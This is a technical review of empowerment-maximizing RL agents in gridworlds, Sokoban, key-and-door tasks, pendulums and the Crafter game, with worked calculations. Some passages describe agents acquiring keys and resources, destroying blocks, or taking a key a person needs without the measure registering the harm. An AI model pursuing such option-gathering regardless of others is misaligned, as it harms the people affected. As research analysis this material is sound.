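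Kim and Polani, in *Exploring Empowerment as a Basis for Quantifying Sustainability* (2009), propose a different correction, which they call sustainable empowerment. They give the example of a robot that can travel a distance d on one battery charge. From its charging station it can reach any position up to d away, but if it goes farther than d/2 it will never get home. Sustainable empowerment counts only the states from which the agent can return. In a deterministic world with a horizon of n steps,

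E_sust(s) = log₂(number of states s′ such that the agent can get from s to s′ in n steps and from s′ back to s in n steps)

Kim and Polani computed ordinary and sustainable empowerment for a landscape with a high ridge, steep ledges on either side and a low plain. The agent can always step down but can step up only if the slope is gentle. Ordinary empowerment is highest on the ridge and on the plain, but sustainable empowerment on the ridge is more than 2 bits below its maximum. This means that from the ridge the agent can reach, and return from, less than a quarter as many places as it can from the best positions. An agent that Ji and colleagues trained on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb stayed at the top, like the hiker in their example. Kim and Polani's results are maps, with no moving agent, but the two measures clearly differ in places that are easier to leave than to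 return to.

In the ledge example, sustainable empowerment encourages the agent to take an irreversible step. Before the drop, the agent can return from only the four corridor cells, which gives 2 bits. After the drop, it can return from all 61 cells within reach, which gives 5.93 bits. Sustainable empowerment therefore raises the agent's gain from jumping from 0.44 bits to 3.93. Even when the agent's horizon covers the whole field of F cells, it now compares 4 cells with F instead of F + 4 with F, so it jumps into any field of more than four cells.

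This happens because the measure scores states regardless of how the agent gets into them. It excludes places the agent couldn't return from later, but doesn't account for whether the agent can undo the step it is about to take.

For the non-climbing agent, sustainable empowerment would correct the inflated score by counting only the nine surface cells, which gives 3.17 bits. It would also remove the agent's incentive to stay on the surface. After falling one level, the agent could hollow out that layer and again move back and forth among nine cells, so both levels would score the same if only position counts. Salge and colleagues mention sustainable empowerment as a remedy for the overcounting, but they didn't run the agent with it.

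To make an agent avoid irreversible steps, a designer would have to apply the return condition to its actions. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a method that could be used to estimate how likely the agent is to return after each action. Whenever the agent acts, the program checks whether it comes back to the state it left within K steps. It records a 1 if the agent does and a 0 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average for each combination of state and action. The drop from the ledge would score zero every time, but the agent would have to jump at least once to find out. The average also depends on what the agent happens to do next, so an agent that walked away across an open floor and never turned around would get a low score for a step it could easily have reversed.

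### Boxes that can get stuck

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an irreversible mistake traps a box but leaves the player free to move. The player can push boxes around a grid of walls but can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there for good (*PACE*, 2026). Anthony and colleagues ran soft-horizon empowerment on levels without target squares for the boxes. They counted distinct states of the whole game, including the positions of the boxes, so trapping a box reduces the player's empowerment even if the player can still go anywhere.

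In the first level, a single box blocks a doorway. The method had to select two of the 256 possible four-step sequences, and Anthony and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times. When it considered three further steps, 48 percent of the selected sequences pushed the box to one side of the door and 47 percent pushed it into the doorway, where it blocked the player's way. The method sorts sequences into groups with similar futures and takes the best one from each group, so it had to return a second strategy even if, like blocking the doorway, it looks like a poor choice for an agent that seeks options.

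With three further steps, the agent favored moving the box right away, but with five, 93 percent of the selected sequences left it where it was. The best position was the cell just below the box, from which the player could still push it either way. From there the player could reach 38 different states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) if it cleared the door immediately.

The second level has three boxes, each in a small puzzle where a wrong push traps it permanently. The roughly 268 million possible 14-step sequences lead to only 229 different states, and only 13 of the sequences fully retrieve a box. The method selected four sequences per run and considered five further steps. Over 100 runs, the selected sequences included one that fully retrieved the first box 81 percent of the time, the second 43 percent and the third 69 percent. The second box was the hardest because 14 steps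 aren't enough to bring it all the way through its doorway, so moving it as far as possible counts as fully retrieving it.

Thirty-five percent of runs recovered all three boxes, and 58 percent recovered at least two. Combined with the rates for the single boxes, these figures imply that every run recovered at least one. Chance can't explain this, since four end states picked at random from the 229 would include any particular end state less than 2 percent of the time. But the four sequences are alternative plans from the same starting position, so a run that "recovers" three boxes has found a way to free each of them but hasn't freed all three in a single game.

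The method had an exact model of the game. An agent that relies on learned estimates can make the mistake that the Sokoban player avoids. Ji and colleagues tested agents in a simulated soccer arena where empowerment covered only the ball's position. Agents trained with LatentGCE, an earlier estimation method, didn't reach the ball consistently, and when they did, they kicked it into the corner of the arena, where they should have had little control over it. Gregor and colleagues also tested an agent on a grid with three pushable blocks, and it learned to reach about 1,200 distinguishable states. That agent was learning to use its options, so we can't infer from this result whether it would avoid getting a block stuck.

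The Sokoban player keeps boxes out of corners because its empowerment calculation includes their positions, and a movable box gives it more states to bring about. The flying agent's calculation includes only its own position, and it destroys blocks in its way. Both agents protect the range of states they can reach later, and the state of the world matters only as far as it affects that range. Even requiring steps to be reversible wouldn't necessarily protect the world. Kim and Polani point out that, from the agent's perspective, a step is reversible if the agent can restore its original sensor reading. If the sensor covers only position, the flying agent can destroy a block and still meet the requirement by flying back to where it started.

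## Keys, doors and carried objects

A key lets an agent reach new places only if the agent can carry it to a locked door, so the horizon has to cover the pickup, the walk and at least one step past the door. The agent that bridged the lava had an easier case, because each stage of its work with a block raised its empowerment. Mohamed and Rezende ran an experiment with a key and a door in 2015, and Ji and colleagues did so again in *The Geometry of Empowerment*.

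### Eleven cells and a locked door

Cells 1 to 11 lie in a row, with a locked door between cells 6 and 7 and a key in cell 3. The agent starts on the left side of the door. On each turn it can move one cell, stay where it is or, in cell 3, pick up the key. The key opens the door without an extra action, the agent can't put it down again, and the sensor covers only position. With a horizon of five steps, the agent can reach this many cells:

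| Agent's cell | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (2.58 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| 2 | 6 (2.58 bits) | 7 (2.81 bits) |
| 3 | 7 (2.81 bits) | 8 (3.00 bits) |
| 4 | 6 (2.58 bits) | 9 (3.17 bits) |
| 5 | 6 (2.58 bits) | 10 (3.32 bits) |
| 6 | 6 (2.58 bits) | 11 (3.46 bits) |

Without the key, the agent can get anywhere on the left side in five steps, so almost every cell scores the same. Cell 3 is the only starting cell from which it can pick up the key and still have the four steps it needs to reach cell 7. From cell 2 or 4, it must first step onto cell 3, so it can get no farther than cell 6 after the pickup.

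The key therefore attracts a greedy agent only from the two cells next to it. From cell 4, the agent's empowerment rises when it steps onto cell 3, again when it picks up the key, and then with every step to the door. In cells 1, 5 and 6, all its moves tie. If it breaks ties by choosing at random between left, right and staying, it needs nine actions on average to get from the door to cell 4. If it breaks ties by staying put, it never gets there. A planning agent always fetches the key, since no cell on the way has lower empowerment than the one it started from.

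*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) compares an agent's empowerment in gridworlds with and without a key in its possession, and uses the gain to measure the key's value to the agent. In the row, the gain is zero when the agent stands in cell 1, 0.19 bits in cell 3 and 0.87 bits at the door.

The horizon matters even more:

| Horizon | Cells from which the key attracts a greedy agent | Cells reachable from cell 3, before and after pickup | Best cells for an agent with the key |
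|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 6 and 7 | 5 to 7 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 7 and 8 | 6 |
| 7 | All on the left side | 9 and 10 | 4 to 8 |
| 8 | All on the left side | 10 and 11 | 3 to 9 |
| 9 | All on the left side | 11 and 11 | 2 to 10 |
| 12 or more | None | 11 and 11 | All |

With a horizon of eight steps, the agent comes from anywhere on the left side and takes the key, but then has no reason to carry it to the door. With nine, it walks to the key but has no reason to pick it up, because it can pick it up later and still reach every cell in time. With 12 or more, empowerment is 3.46 bits in every cell, with or without the key, so the key no longer attracts the agent. Empowerment over a fixed horizon is the same whether the agent holds the key or could still fetch it in time. Lengthening the horizon therefore first strengthens the agent's incentive to take the key and then removes that incentive,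 at least as long as nothing can happen to the key in the meantime.

### The key experiment of 2015

Mohamed and Rezende placed their agent in a world of two rooms separated by a door, with a key that opens it. The horizon was again five steps. Empowerment is highest near the key until the agent has it, and then peaks close to the door. The row produces the same two peaks at the same horizon.

As in the lava tasks, the agent had only images to go by, so the method uses mutual information in the opposite direction from the formula given earlier:

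I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

This measures how well the outcome reveals the action sequence, instead of how well the action sequence predicts the outcome. The two give the same number, but working backward from the outcome doesn't require a model of the world. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A neural network called the source, ω, proposes sequences of five actions from the current state.
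2. A second network, the decoder q, receives the first and last states and guesses which actions came between them. It learns from the agent's own past, where the right answer is on record.
3. The decoder's guesses give a lower bound on the mutual information: I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + E[log q(A | S′, s)]. Imperfect guesses only make the bound lower.
4. The source shifts probability toward sequences that the decoder can recognize from their results, and the two networks continue to train in turn.
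5. The agent applies the greedy rule to the resulting estimates.

Suppose the source sequence is sampled uniformly from eight options, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. If the decoder always assigns the right sequence a probability of 1, the bound is 3 bits. If it always assigns the right sequence a probability of one half, the second term is −1 and the bound is 2 bits. If it assigns all eight sequences equal probability, the bound is zero.

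Step 4 also gives the empowerment estimate. The best source gives each sequence a probability proportional to exp(β E[log q]), where β is a constant that controls how random the source is. The sum of these exponential terms over all sequences is Z(s), and empowerment is log Z(s) divided by β. In a deterministic world with a perfect decoder and β = 1, Z(s) is the number of reachable places, because the decoder's probabilities for the sequences that lead to each place add up to one. Another network learns to output log Z(s) directly from the state, so the agent doesn't have to sum over thousands of sequences at every move.

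To check the estimates, Mohamed and Rezende computed exact values for static rooms with at most 400 states, but not for the key world. In a world of two rooms, the learned and exact values had a correlation of 1.00 and an R² of 0.90. Both figures can be right if the learned values rise and fall with the exact ones but are off by a constant or a scale factor, an error that would not change a greedy agent's choices. The values in that world peaked near the doors. The key map also peaks there after the pickup, which makes sense because an agent with the key can get through a locked door.

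### A peak around the key is not yet a pickup

Unlike the sensor in the row, the images in the 2015 experiment may show whether the key is still on the floor. If they do, taking the key is itself a distinguishable outcome, as is moving a box that the agent can push. A key that opened nothing could therefore also produce a peak. Suppose the sensor in the row covers position and whether the agent has the key, and the door stays locked for good. With five steps, the agent can bring about 12 different outcomes from cells 2, 3 and 4, 11 from cells 1 and 5, and 9 from cell 6, so the map peaks around a key that opens nothing.

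With this wider sensor, a greedy agent may also decline to take a working key if it can't put the key back. From cell 3 it can bring about 13 outcomes before the pickup, six without the key and seven with it. Afterward it can bring about only eight, because it can no longer choose to be without the key. Even at the door it can bring about only 11, so it would do best to stay beside the key without picking it up. If it could put the key back in cell 3, the count after the pickup would rise to 14, and it would take the key.

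*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* shows a similar pattern in an earlier map of three-step empowerment for a taxi on a five-by-five grid. A passenger waits at one of four stops and wants to go to another, and the state includes the passenger's location. Empowerment is higher within two steps of the passenger's stop, because the taxi can get there and load the passenger within three steps. Once the passenger is on board, empowerment is higher near the destination instead. This increase is larger because a delivery returns the taxi to the center of the grid and creates a new passenger.

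These peaks are exactly the places a taxi driver needs to visit, and according to the paper, an agent that follows them should find those places faster than one that explores blindly. However, the extra options at the stop exist only while the passenger is still waiting. A greedy taxi might drive up to the passenger and stay there, since loading the passenger would use up the option without yet bringing the destination within reach. For the key in their 2015 paper, Mohamed and Rezende likewise report where the peaks are, but not how often a greedy agent takes the key and goes through the door.

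### Attempts to repeat the method

*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an estimator called LatentGCE and compared it with older ones, including the 2015 method, on two simple physical systems whose correct empowerment maps the researchers knew. The 2015 method produced the right map for a ball in a box, where empowerment is highest in the center. It failed for a pendulum, where empowerment is highest in the upright position, and failed again when it had to work from images.

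In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues reimplemented Mohamed and Rezende's method and found that it missed the high-empowerment regions of both the pendulum and the ball. This matches Zhao and colleagues' earlier comparison for the pendulum but not for the ball, where they had reported success, although Ji and colleagues describe their result as reproducing that comparison. The 2026 maps each come from a single training run, and the new version had to follow the description in Mohamed and Rezende's paper because they had published no code. Either fact could explain the disagreement about the ball.

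Ji and colleagues also found that training was unstable in larger tasks. Because the decoder shapes the source, errors in the decoder made the source's updates erratic, which degraded the data the agent collected next.

These failures give more reason to doubt the method as a general tool than to doubt the key map. The pendulum and the ball are controlled with continuous forces, while the key world has only a few discrete actions, and exact counting in the row gives the same peaks. But the good agreement in static rooms is weak evidence of the method's accuracy elsewhere, and a calculation closer to the exact one would be a better way to study how a key affects an agent.

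### The key experiment of 2026

*The Geometry of Empowerment* contains such a calculation. Ji and colleagues used a deterministic five-by-five grid with walls, in which the agent starts at the bottom of a hallway and the key lies at the top. Without the key, the agent can't enter the regions beyond the walls. It can move in four directions, stay where it is, pick up the key, or drop it at the square where it found it.

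To calculate the empowerment of a state, the researchers drew 1,000 random reward functions and used a solver to find the best behavior for each. They treated these behaviors as candidate skills and used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find the most informative mix. The result is a lower bound on empowerment, because the search can miss some useful skills. The researchers then trained a planning agent on these values.

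The agent walks up the hallway, picks up the key, and returns to the center of the grid, where it stays, holding the key. In an open grid of the same size without a key, an agent also goes to the center and stays there. In the grid with the key, the center lies on a straight line between the starting square and the key, so an agent that valued only a central position would have had no reason to continue to the end of the hallway.

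The discount factor was 0.99, which corresponds to looking about 100 steps ahead. In the row, a fixed horizon of that length would leave the agent indifferent to the key. It would do so here as well, because the agent can put the key back and so can get from any state to any other. The attraction survives because this version of empowerment samples the future at a random moment, and time spent fetching the key is time in which all the skills look alike. Ji and colleagues show that K skills leading to K separate end points one step away give an empowerment of γ log K. By the same reasoning, if the skills share their first steps and reach separate end points only after d steps, then

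E = γᵈ log₂ K

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent one step away from each of 16 end points has 3.96 bits of empowerment. If it first has to take ten actions to fetch a key, it has 3.58 bits. Empowerment is therefore higher when the agent already has the key than when it still has to fetch it, even with a very long horizon.

Only one path is published, but repeated runs should differ little because the world is deterministic and the values are nearly exact. This experiment also lacks a comparison with a key that opens nothing. The agent's return to the center partly makes up for that, because if the agent were attracted only by the choice between holding the key and dropping it, the best place would be at or near the square where it can do both.

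### Keys on the way to a reward

The agents in both experiments with keys had no task. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) instead rewarded agents for reaching a goal and added a bonus inspired by empowerment. Two networks predict what the agent will see next, but only one receives the agent's action as input. The bonus is the difference between their prediction errors. It covers only one step ahead and depends on the action the agent actually takes, so it only roughly approximates effective empowerment and doesn't measure which rooms a key would open later.

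The researchers trained each agent ten times per task and recorded how many time steps it needed to solve it:

| Task | No bonus | Empowerment bonus | Curiosity bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms, unlocked doors | 6.7 million | 0.67 million | 0.33 million |
| Key and locked door | 2.8 million | 2.7 million | 1.2 million |
| Key behind a door, second door locked | 0.25 million | 0.21 million | 0.28 million |

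The empowerment bonus made a large difference only where the agent needed no key. It had no measurable effect in the simpler key task. In the other key task, it shortened learning by about a sixth (p = 0.041), but Massari and colleagues used one-sided tests and chose their direction after looking at the training curves. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08. This pattern is consistent with the row, where an agent with a short horizon doesn't detect the value of a key. It is not evidence against an agent acquiring keys when it looks far enough ahead.

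### What taking the key costs

None of these keys weighs anything or gets in the agent's way, but real objects may do both. Suppose carrying the key in the row halved the agent's speed. With a horizon of five steps, an agent in cell 3 could reach six cells before picking up the key but only five afterward, so a greedy agent would leave the key where it is.

Taking a key also requires only the steps to reach it and the pickup action. The key belongs to nobody, and nobody is worse off after the agent takes it, so these experiments don't test whether an agent would steal a key or leave it for someone else. The empowerment measure alone doesn't distinguish these cases. If cell 11 of the row held a person who needed the key to get out, every number in the first table would stay the same, provided that the agent could still enter the cell and the person did nothing to stop it.

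## Central positions, doorways and balance points

When there is nothing to pick up, an agent can raise its empowerment only by moving to a better position, usually farther from walls. On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stand still can reach 25 cells within three steps. In the corner of a large room it can reach only 10. In a cross made of four long corridors, it can reach 13 cells from the middle, but only 7 from a cell deep inside one of the arms.

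An agent stops being drawn toward the middle of a room once the walls are out of reach. With a three-step horizon, every cell with at least three free cells on each side scores the same, so an agent in a very large room has no reason to seek the exact center. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017) observed the same effect in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, using a simulated ball in a box. Their agent could push the ball slightly in any direction, and the walls absorbed any push against them. It learned how the ball moves from data and was trained to collect as much empowerment as possible along its path. Under random control, the ball tended to get stuck at the walls. The trained agent steered it toward the center and then showed no further preference, because no wall was within its horizon.

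In a second experiment, four balls shared a box. Each had its own controller and measured the distance to its surroundings with 40 laser beams. The balls again moved toward the center, where they were closer together than randomly controlled balls but bumped into each other less. Karl and colleagues explain that a ball's movements change its laser readings more when another ball is nearby. The balls therefore gathered partly because of their sensors, and not only because of the space in the middle.

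### When a doorway beats the middle of a room

Suppose two rooms of five by five cells lie side by side, with a one-cell doorway halfway along the wall between them. If the sensor covers only position, the agent can reach this many cells:

| Horizon | From the doorway | From the middle of a room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (1.58 bits) | 5 (2.32 bits) |
| 3 | 19 (4.25 bits) | 22 (4.46 bits) |
| 4 | 29 (4.86 bits) | 27 (4.75 bits) |
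| 5 | 39 (5.29 bits) | 30 (4.91 bits) |
| 7 | 51 (5.67 bits) | 40 (5.32 bits) |
| 10 or more | 51 (5.67 bits) | 51 (5.67 bits) |

On a map of two rooms joined by a doorway, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead has low empowerment in the doorway because there are walls on two sides. When the agent looks 4 to 13 steps ahead, its empowerment is higher in the doorway than in the middle of a room because it can get well into both rooms. A greedy agent that looks five steps ahead walks from the middle of a room to the doorway and stays there. At 14 or more steps, empowerment is the same everywhere on the map.

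Ji and colleagues found a similar shift in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, using eight-by-eight grids with walls and the same nearly exact calculation as in their key experiment. With a discount factor of 0.5, which means looking about two steps ahead, empowerment is high at a central door and in the middle of each half. With 0.95, or about 20 steps, the high values follow the location of the door. The experiment mapped empowerment across the grids but did not have an agent move toward the high values.

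The maps in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* cover the other end of the range. At 32 steps, the map of a small gridworld is almost uniform. The paper's remedy is to add up the empowerment for every horizon, giving longer horizons less weight:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

The short horizons keep the map from becoming uniform, but they also favor open space. In the two-room example, this sum ranks the middle of a room above the doorway for every λ up to 0.99. Ji and colleagues also use a discount factor, but they apply it to the time at which they sample the future state, and at 0.95 their maps favor the doorway. Two agents that maximize "discounted empowerment" can therefore prefer different places.

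A passage can also be too long to attract an agent. Zhao and colleagues simulated a ball in a box of 20 by 20 units. A thick wall with two tunnels, each 10 units long, divides the box in half. The ball moves at most half a unit per step in each direction, so with a horizon of five steps it can't get out of a tunnel when it starts near the middle. Empowerment is low there, even though the tunnels are the only connection between the halves.

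The researchers then trained agents to reach a goal on the other side, with a reward of 1 for arriving plus β times the empowerment of each state along the way. The narrower tunnel was closer to the goal. The higher β was, the more the agents preferred the longer route through the wider tunnel. Zhao and colleagues present this as attention to safety, which is reasonable because the ball has more room to correct its course in the wider tunnel. But nothing in either tunnel could hurt the ball, so the experiment shows that the agents trade a faster arrival for freedom of movement.

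Even with a long enough horizon, an agent can miss a passage because it samples too few action sequences. Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, returned to the block world and put the agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge leading to a much larger area. The agent looks ten steps ahead, which gives about 62 billion possible sequences. Crossing the bridge takes one particular series of four moves, which random sequences rarely contain.

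Each version of the agent could simulate up to 10,000 actions per decision and was run 100 times. The version that sampled at random, like the 2014 agent, started toward the bridge in 2 percent of runs. Another version used a tree search that spends more effort on first moves that have already led to new places. With three further improvements, it started across in 52 percent of runs. Both versions pursued the same goal in the same world. The first usually stayed on its platform because it had failed to find out what lay beyond the bridge, though an observer might think it was afraid of the lava.

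### What the theorems say about central states

Ji and colleagues also proved two results that connect empowerment to centrality. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

If the future follows p, the divergence is the average number of bits of evidence that one observation provides for p over q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

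From a state s, each behavior of the agent leads to its own probability distribution over future states. Call the set of all these distributions P(s). Now choose a single reference distribution q that is as close as possible to even the most distant member of the set. The first theorem states that the remaining distance is the potential empowerment of s:

E_pot(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p‖q)

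Potential empowerment is thus the radius of the set of reachable futures. For example, if an agent can go straight to any of 16 end points, the best reference distribution gives each a probability of 1/16, and each trip differs from it by log₂ 16 = 4 bits. For a state with four end points, the radius is 2 bits. The theorem also shows that the most informative skills all lie at the edge of the set, at the same distance from the reference.

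The center in this theorem is a distribution over futures, which need not correspond to a central place on the floor. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment looks for the state with the largest radius. In an empty square room that state is in the middle, but on the hard-to-climb hill it was at the top. Ji and colleagues extend to an agent's behaviors a standard result of information theory, that channel capacity equals this kind of radius. The result explains what empowerment measures, but whether empowerment peaks in the middle of a given room or at a door still has to be calculated.

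The second result concerns time. Suppose an agent makes repeated attempts to end up in a particular future state, starting from s each time. Let T(s₊) be the average number of attempts it needs to end up in s₊ if it picks a new skill at random for every attempt, and T(s₊ | z) the average number if it always uses skill z. Then

E_pot(s) = max over π of the average of [log₂ T(s₊) − log₂ T(s₊ | z)]

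where the average is over the skills z and the states s₊ they lead to. With eight skills that reliably end in eight different places, picking at random takes eight attempts on average to reach a given place, and committing to the right skill takes one. The difference between the logarithms is 3 bits, which is also the empowerment. "Time saved" here means a ratio of attempts, not a number of steps, although Ji and colleagues prove a related result for an agent that continues from wherever it has arrived.

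This fits a doorway well, since an agent that keeps switching between left and right wastes many attempts, while one that commits quickly reaches its target room. Ji and colleagues accordingly title the result "Bottleneck states are high potential empowerment states". However, the equation holds for every state, including those in the middle of a long tunnel, where a short horizon gives a low value, so the evidence that doorways score high comes from the maps.

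Ji and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv that related empowerment to closeness centrality, which ranks the places in a network by how near they are to all the others. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone conclude that an empowerment-maximizing agent waits roughly where the expected distance to a randomly chosen goal is smallest. They compare the agent to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick.

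In the two rooms, empowerment corresponds only roughly to closeness centrality. The doorway is on average 4.2 steps from the other cells and the middle of a room is 4.9, so the doorway has higher closeness centrality. But it has higher empowerment only for horizons of four to nine steps.

### Why an upright pendulum scores high

A pendulum on a motor has neither walls nor doors, but its position still affects how much the motor can do. Near the top, gravity pulls the pendulum farther in whichever direction it starts to move. Near the bottom, gravity pulls it back. For a one-meter pendulum without friction, the angle that results from a small push grows with time t in proportion to

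- sinh(3.13t) at the top
- sin(3.13t) at the bottom

where t is in seconds. After 0.6 seconds, the same push has moved the pendulum 3.35 times as far from the top as it would have from the bottom. The results of different pushes are therefore farther apart and easier to distinguish through a noisy sensor. If the sensor covers only the angle, this is worth up to log₂ 3.35, or about 1.7 bits.

Without noise, every push would lead to a slightly different state, so all positions would have the same empowerment. Jung and colleagues therefore added noise to the simulation. With too little noise, empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere, and with too much, the effects of different pushes become indistinguishable. They chose the noise level for each task by trial and error and used the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect. The agents received no reward for balancing, but the researchers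 adjusted these settings with balancing in mind.

In the main pendulum experiment, the agent is given the physics and starts with the pole hanging straight down. Its motor produces at most 5 newton-meters of torque, about half of what is needed to hold the pole horizontal, so it has to swing back and forth to build up speed. It chooses among five torques every 0.2 seconds. It acts greedily, scoring each state's empowerment over the 125 possible sequences of three torques, which cover 0.6 seconds. In the published 20-second run, it swings the pole up, brings it to rest at the top and keeps it there. It follows nearly the same path as a controller the researchers had optimized for this task.

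The agent reaches the top, even though it can't look that far ahead from the bottom, because empowerment rises along the way. Karl and colleagues' map of a similar pendulum shows that the best speed depends on the angle. Partway up, the path to the top requires almost full speed, but at the top empowerment is highest when the pole is still. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt had found the same peak with another approximation in *Efficient Empowerment* (2015).

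Jung and colleagues chose tasks in which the most empowered state is also the one an engineer would want. They point out that an empowerment-maximizing agent would fail if the task were to hold the pole at a slant.

### Balancing without being told the physics

In another version of the pendulum experiment, the agent had to learn the physics. It fitted a statistical model to the movements it had seen, updated the model every ten steps, and added a bonus for actions whose results it couldn't yet predict. Each episode lasted 500 steps and started with the pole hanging down. The agent reached the top after about 250 steps and performed consistently well from the third episode on.

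For comparison, the researchers ran RMAX, a standard algorithm that learns a model while pursuing a reward, in this case for reaching the top quickly and staying there. It needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the range of positions and speeds, and then did somewhat better on that reward than the empowerment-maximizing agent. Empowerment doesn't explain all of the difference in learning speed, because RMAX had to try each cell of its grid separately, while the other agent's model could generalize from a few examples. The empowerment-maximizing agent also received extra credit for unpredictable actions, which is a form of curiosity, so it wasn't guided by empowerment alone.

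The other two systems in the paper used known physics. One was a bicycle moving at 10 kilometers per hour, which falls irreversibly if it leans more than 12 degrees, so a fall counts as death. The agent was tested from 143 combinations of lean and rate of tipping. It kept the bicycle up for 20 seconds from a wide range of them, and many of its failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered. The second system was an acrobot, a two-part pendulum that resembles a gymnast on a high bar and has a motor only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and kept it there. For this task, however, the designers had added a ready-made balancing action that works only close to the handstand, so the agent still had to get there and select it.

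Later researchers replaced the known physics with neural networks. The method of Zhao and colleagues learns how strongly each state amplifies the agent's actions. It treats the result of an action sequence as a linear function of the actions plus noise, which gives

E(s) = max over p of ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ(s)pᵢ)

Here σᵢ(s) is the strength of the effect in one independent direction, and the agent divides a fixed amount of power among these directions as p₁, p₂ and so on. Empowerment is high at the top of a pendulum's swing because the effects are strong there.

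On the pendulum, the empowerment estimates settled after about 200,000 steps and the policy after about a million. The agent also swung the pole up when its only input was pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images. On a cart-pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it, maximizing empowerment brought the pole about as close to upright as two rewards designed for balancing. The agent learned as quickly with empowerment as with the more informative of these rewards, which penalized every deviation from vertical. A simulated one-legged robot, with a horizon of 64 steps, stayed standing through test episodes in which a random policy fell over.

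These researchers also tested the method that Karl and colleagues published in 2017. Its map of the pendulum resembled the correct one, but the agent didn't consistently balance the pole. Karl and colleagues, using exact equations for the physics, had reported that their agent reliably swung the pole up.

Karl and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged robot to balance, this time without giving it the physics. The usual reward for this robot includes penalties for falling and for tilting its head, because it has to balance before it can walk. Empowerment made these penalties unnecessary for balancing, because once the robot has tripped, moving its legs has little effect on anything else.

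### Access, safety and control over others

The doorway is valuable because it gives access to both rooms, and it would be more valuable if it were wider. If we remove the wall between the two rooms, an agent on the same spot can reach 43 cells in five steps instead of 39. Calling the doorway a position of control, like the middle of a room or an upright pole, would suggest that the agent there decides who else gets through. An agent standing in the doorway might block another, but the grids contain only one agent, so the maps give no reason to think that blocking makes the place attractive.

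An empowerment-maximizing agent moves to the middle of a room mostly to avoid losing options. The ball in the box moves away from walls that would stop its pushes from having an effect, and once the walls are out of range, it gains nothing by moving farther. Moving into a doorway is more a way of gaining options, because the agent gives up some of the open space around it for access to a second room.

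An agent that keeps a pole balanced may be avoiding a loss of options or trying to gain them. Any fall would reduce what the agent can do, and the upright position is also where the motor has the most influence. A viewer can't tell the two motives apart from a recording that begins with the pole already balanced, so it helps to compare tasks with different starting positions. The bicycle starts upright and can't get up again after a fall, so its rider has an immediate reason for caution. The pendulum starts at the bottom, where it is stable, and the agent swings it up to a position that it can hold only by constant correction. This is a clear case of gaining options, because an agent that only avoided losing them could leave the pendulum hanging indefinitely.

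The climb doesn't show how much risk the agent would accept, because a pendulum that falls can swing up again. A harder test would start the pendulum safely at the bottom and permanently disable the motor if the pendulum fell from the top.

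## A large-scale test in a survival game and robot simulators

The survival game Crafter requires both caution, which experiments with lava mostly test, and acquisition, which experiments with keys test. Its players grow hungry, thirsty and tired, so they die if they do nothing, but going out for supplies exposes them to zombies, skeletons and lava. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game as a simplified, two-dimensional Minecraft. Every episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 cells. Players collect materials such as wood, stone and iron and use them to make the tools they need to collect rarer materials. At night they see less and meet more zombies, so surviving without a shelter is hard. Hafner also defined 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and defeating a zombie, to measure how far a player gets.

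In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji and colleagues trained agents to maximize potential empowerment in Crafter and three robot simulations. The Crafter agent received no reward for achievements or for staying alive, but it learned to gather materials, make tools, dodge and kill enemies, and build shelters.

### How the algorithm works

To find a state's exact empowerment, one has to find the best set of skills for that state. Crafter has far too many states for this, since a single observation consists of 1,345 numbers. The algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment, instead trains one policy to carry out skills and uses its success to estimate empowerment. A second policy, here called the seeking policy, learns to reach states with high estimates. The two take turns within each training episode:

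1. The seeking policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps. The program records the state the agent has reached, s₀.
2. The program draws a random skill code z and hands control to the skill policy, which follows this code for the rest of the episode. That is 300 steps in the robot simulations and up to 900 in Crafter.
3. A classifier learns to tell from s₀ and a later state which code the skill policy was following.
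4. The skill policy receives more reward the better the classifier recognizes its code, so different codes come to produce different results.
5. The average reward that skills can expect from a state serves as the estimate of its empowerment. The program averages the predictions for eight random codes.
6. The seeking policy receives this estimate as its reward at every step and maximizes the discounted sum.

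The value of skill z from state s₀ is the average, over possible courses of events, of

(1 − γ) Σ γᵏ log₂ [q(z | s₀, sₖ₊₁) / p(z)]

where the sum runs over all steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Here q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct code, and p is the code's probability before the classifier has seen anything. If the networks predict these values correctly, their average over all codes is at most the effective empowerment of the skills, which in turn is at most the potential empowerment of the state. Ji and colleagues also prove that the skills' effective empowerment never falls if the classifier is perfect and each update improves the skills. They point out that real networks don't meet these conditions.

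As in the 2026 key experiment, the discount gives the agent a reason to pick things up before it needs them. In Crafter, the discount factor γ is 0.95, so an agent that must first spend 20 steps finding wood gets only about 36 percent as much empowerment from the wood's uses as an agent that already carries it.

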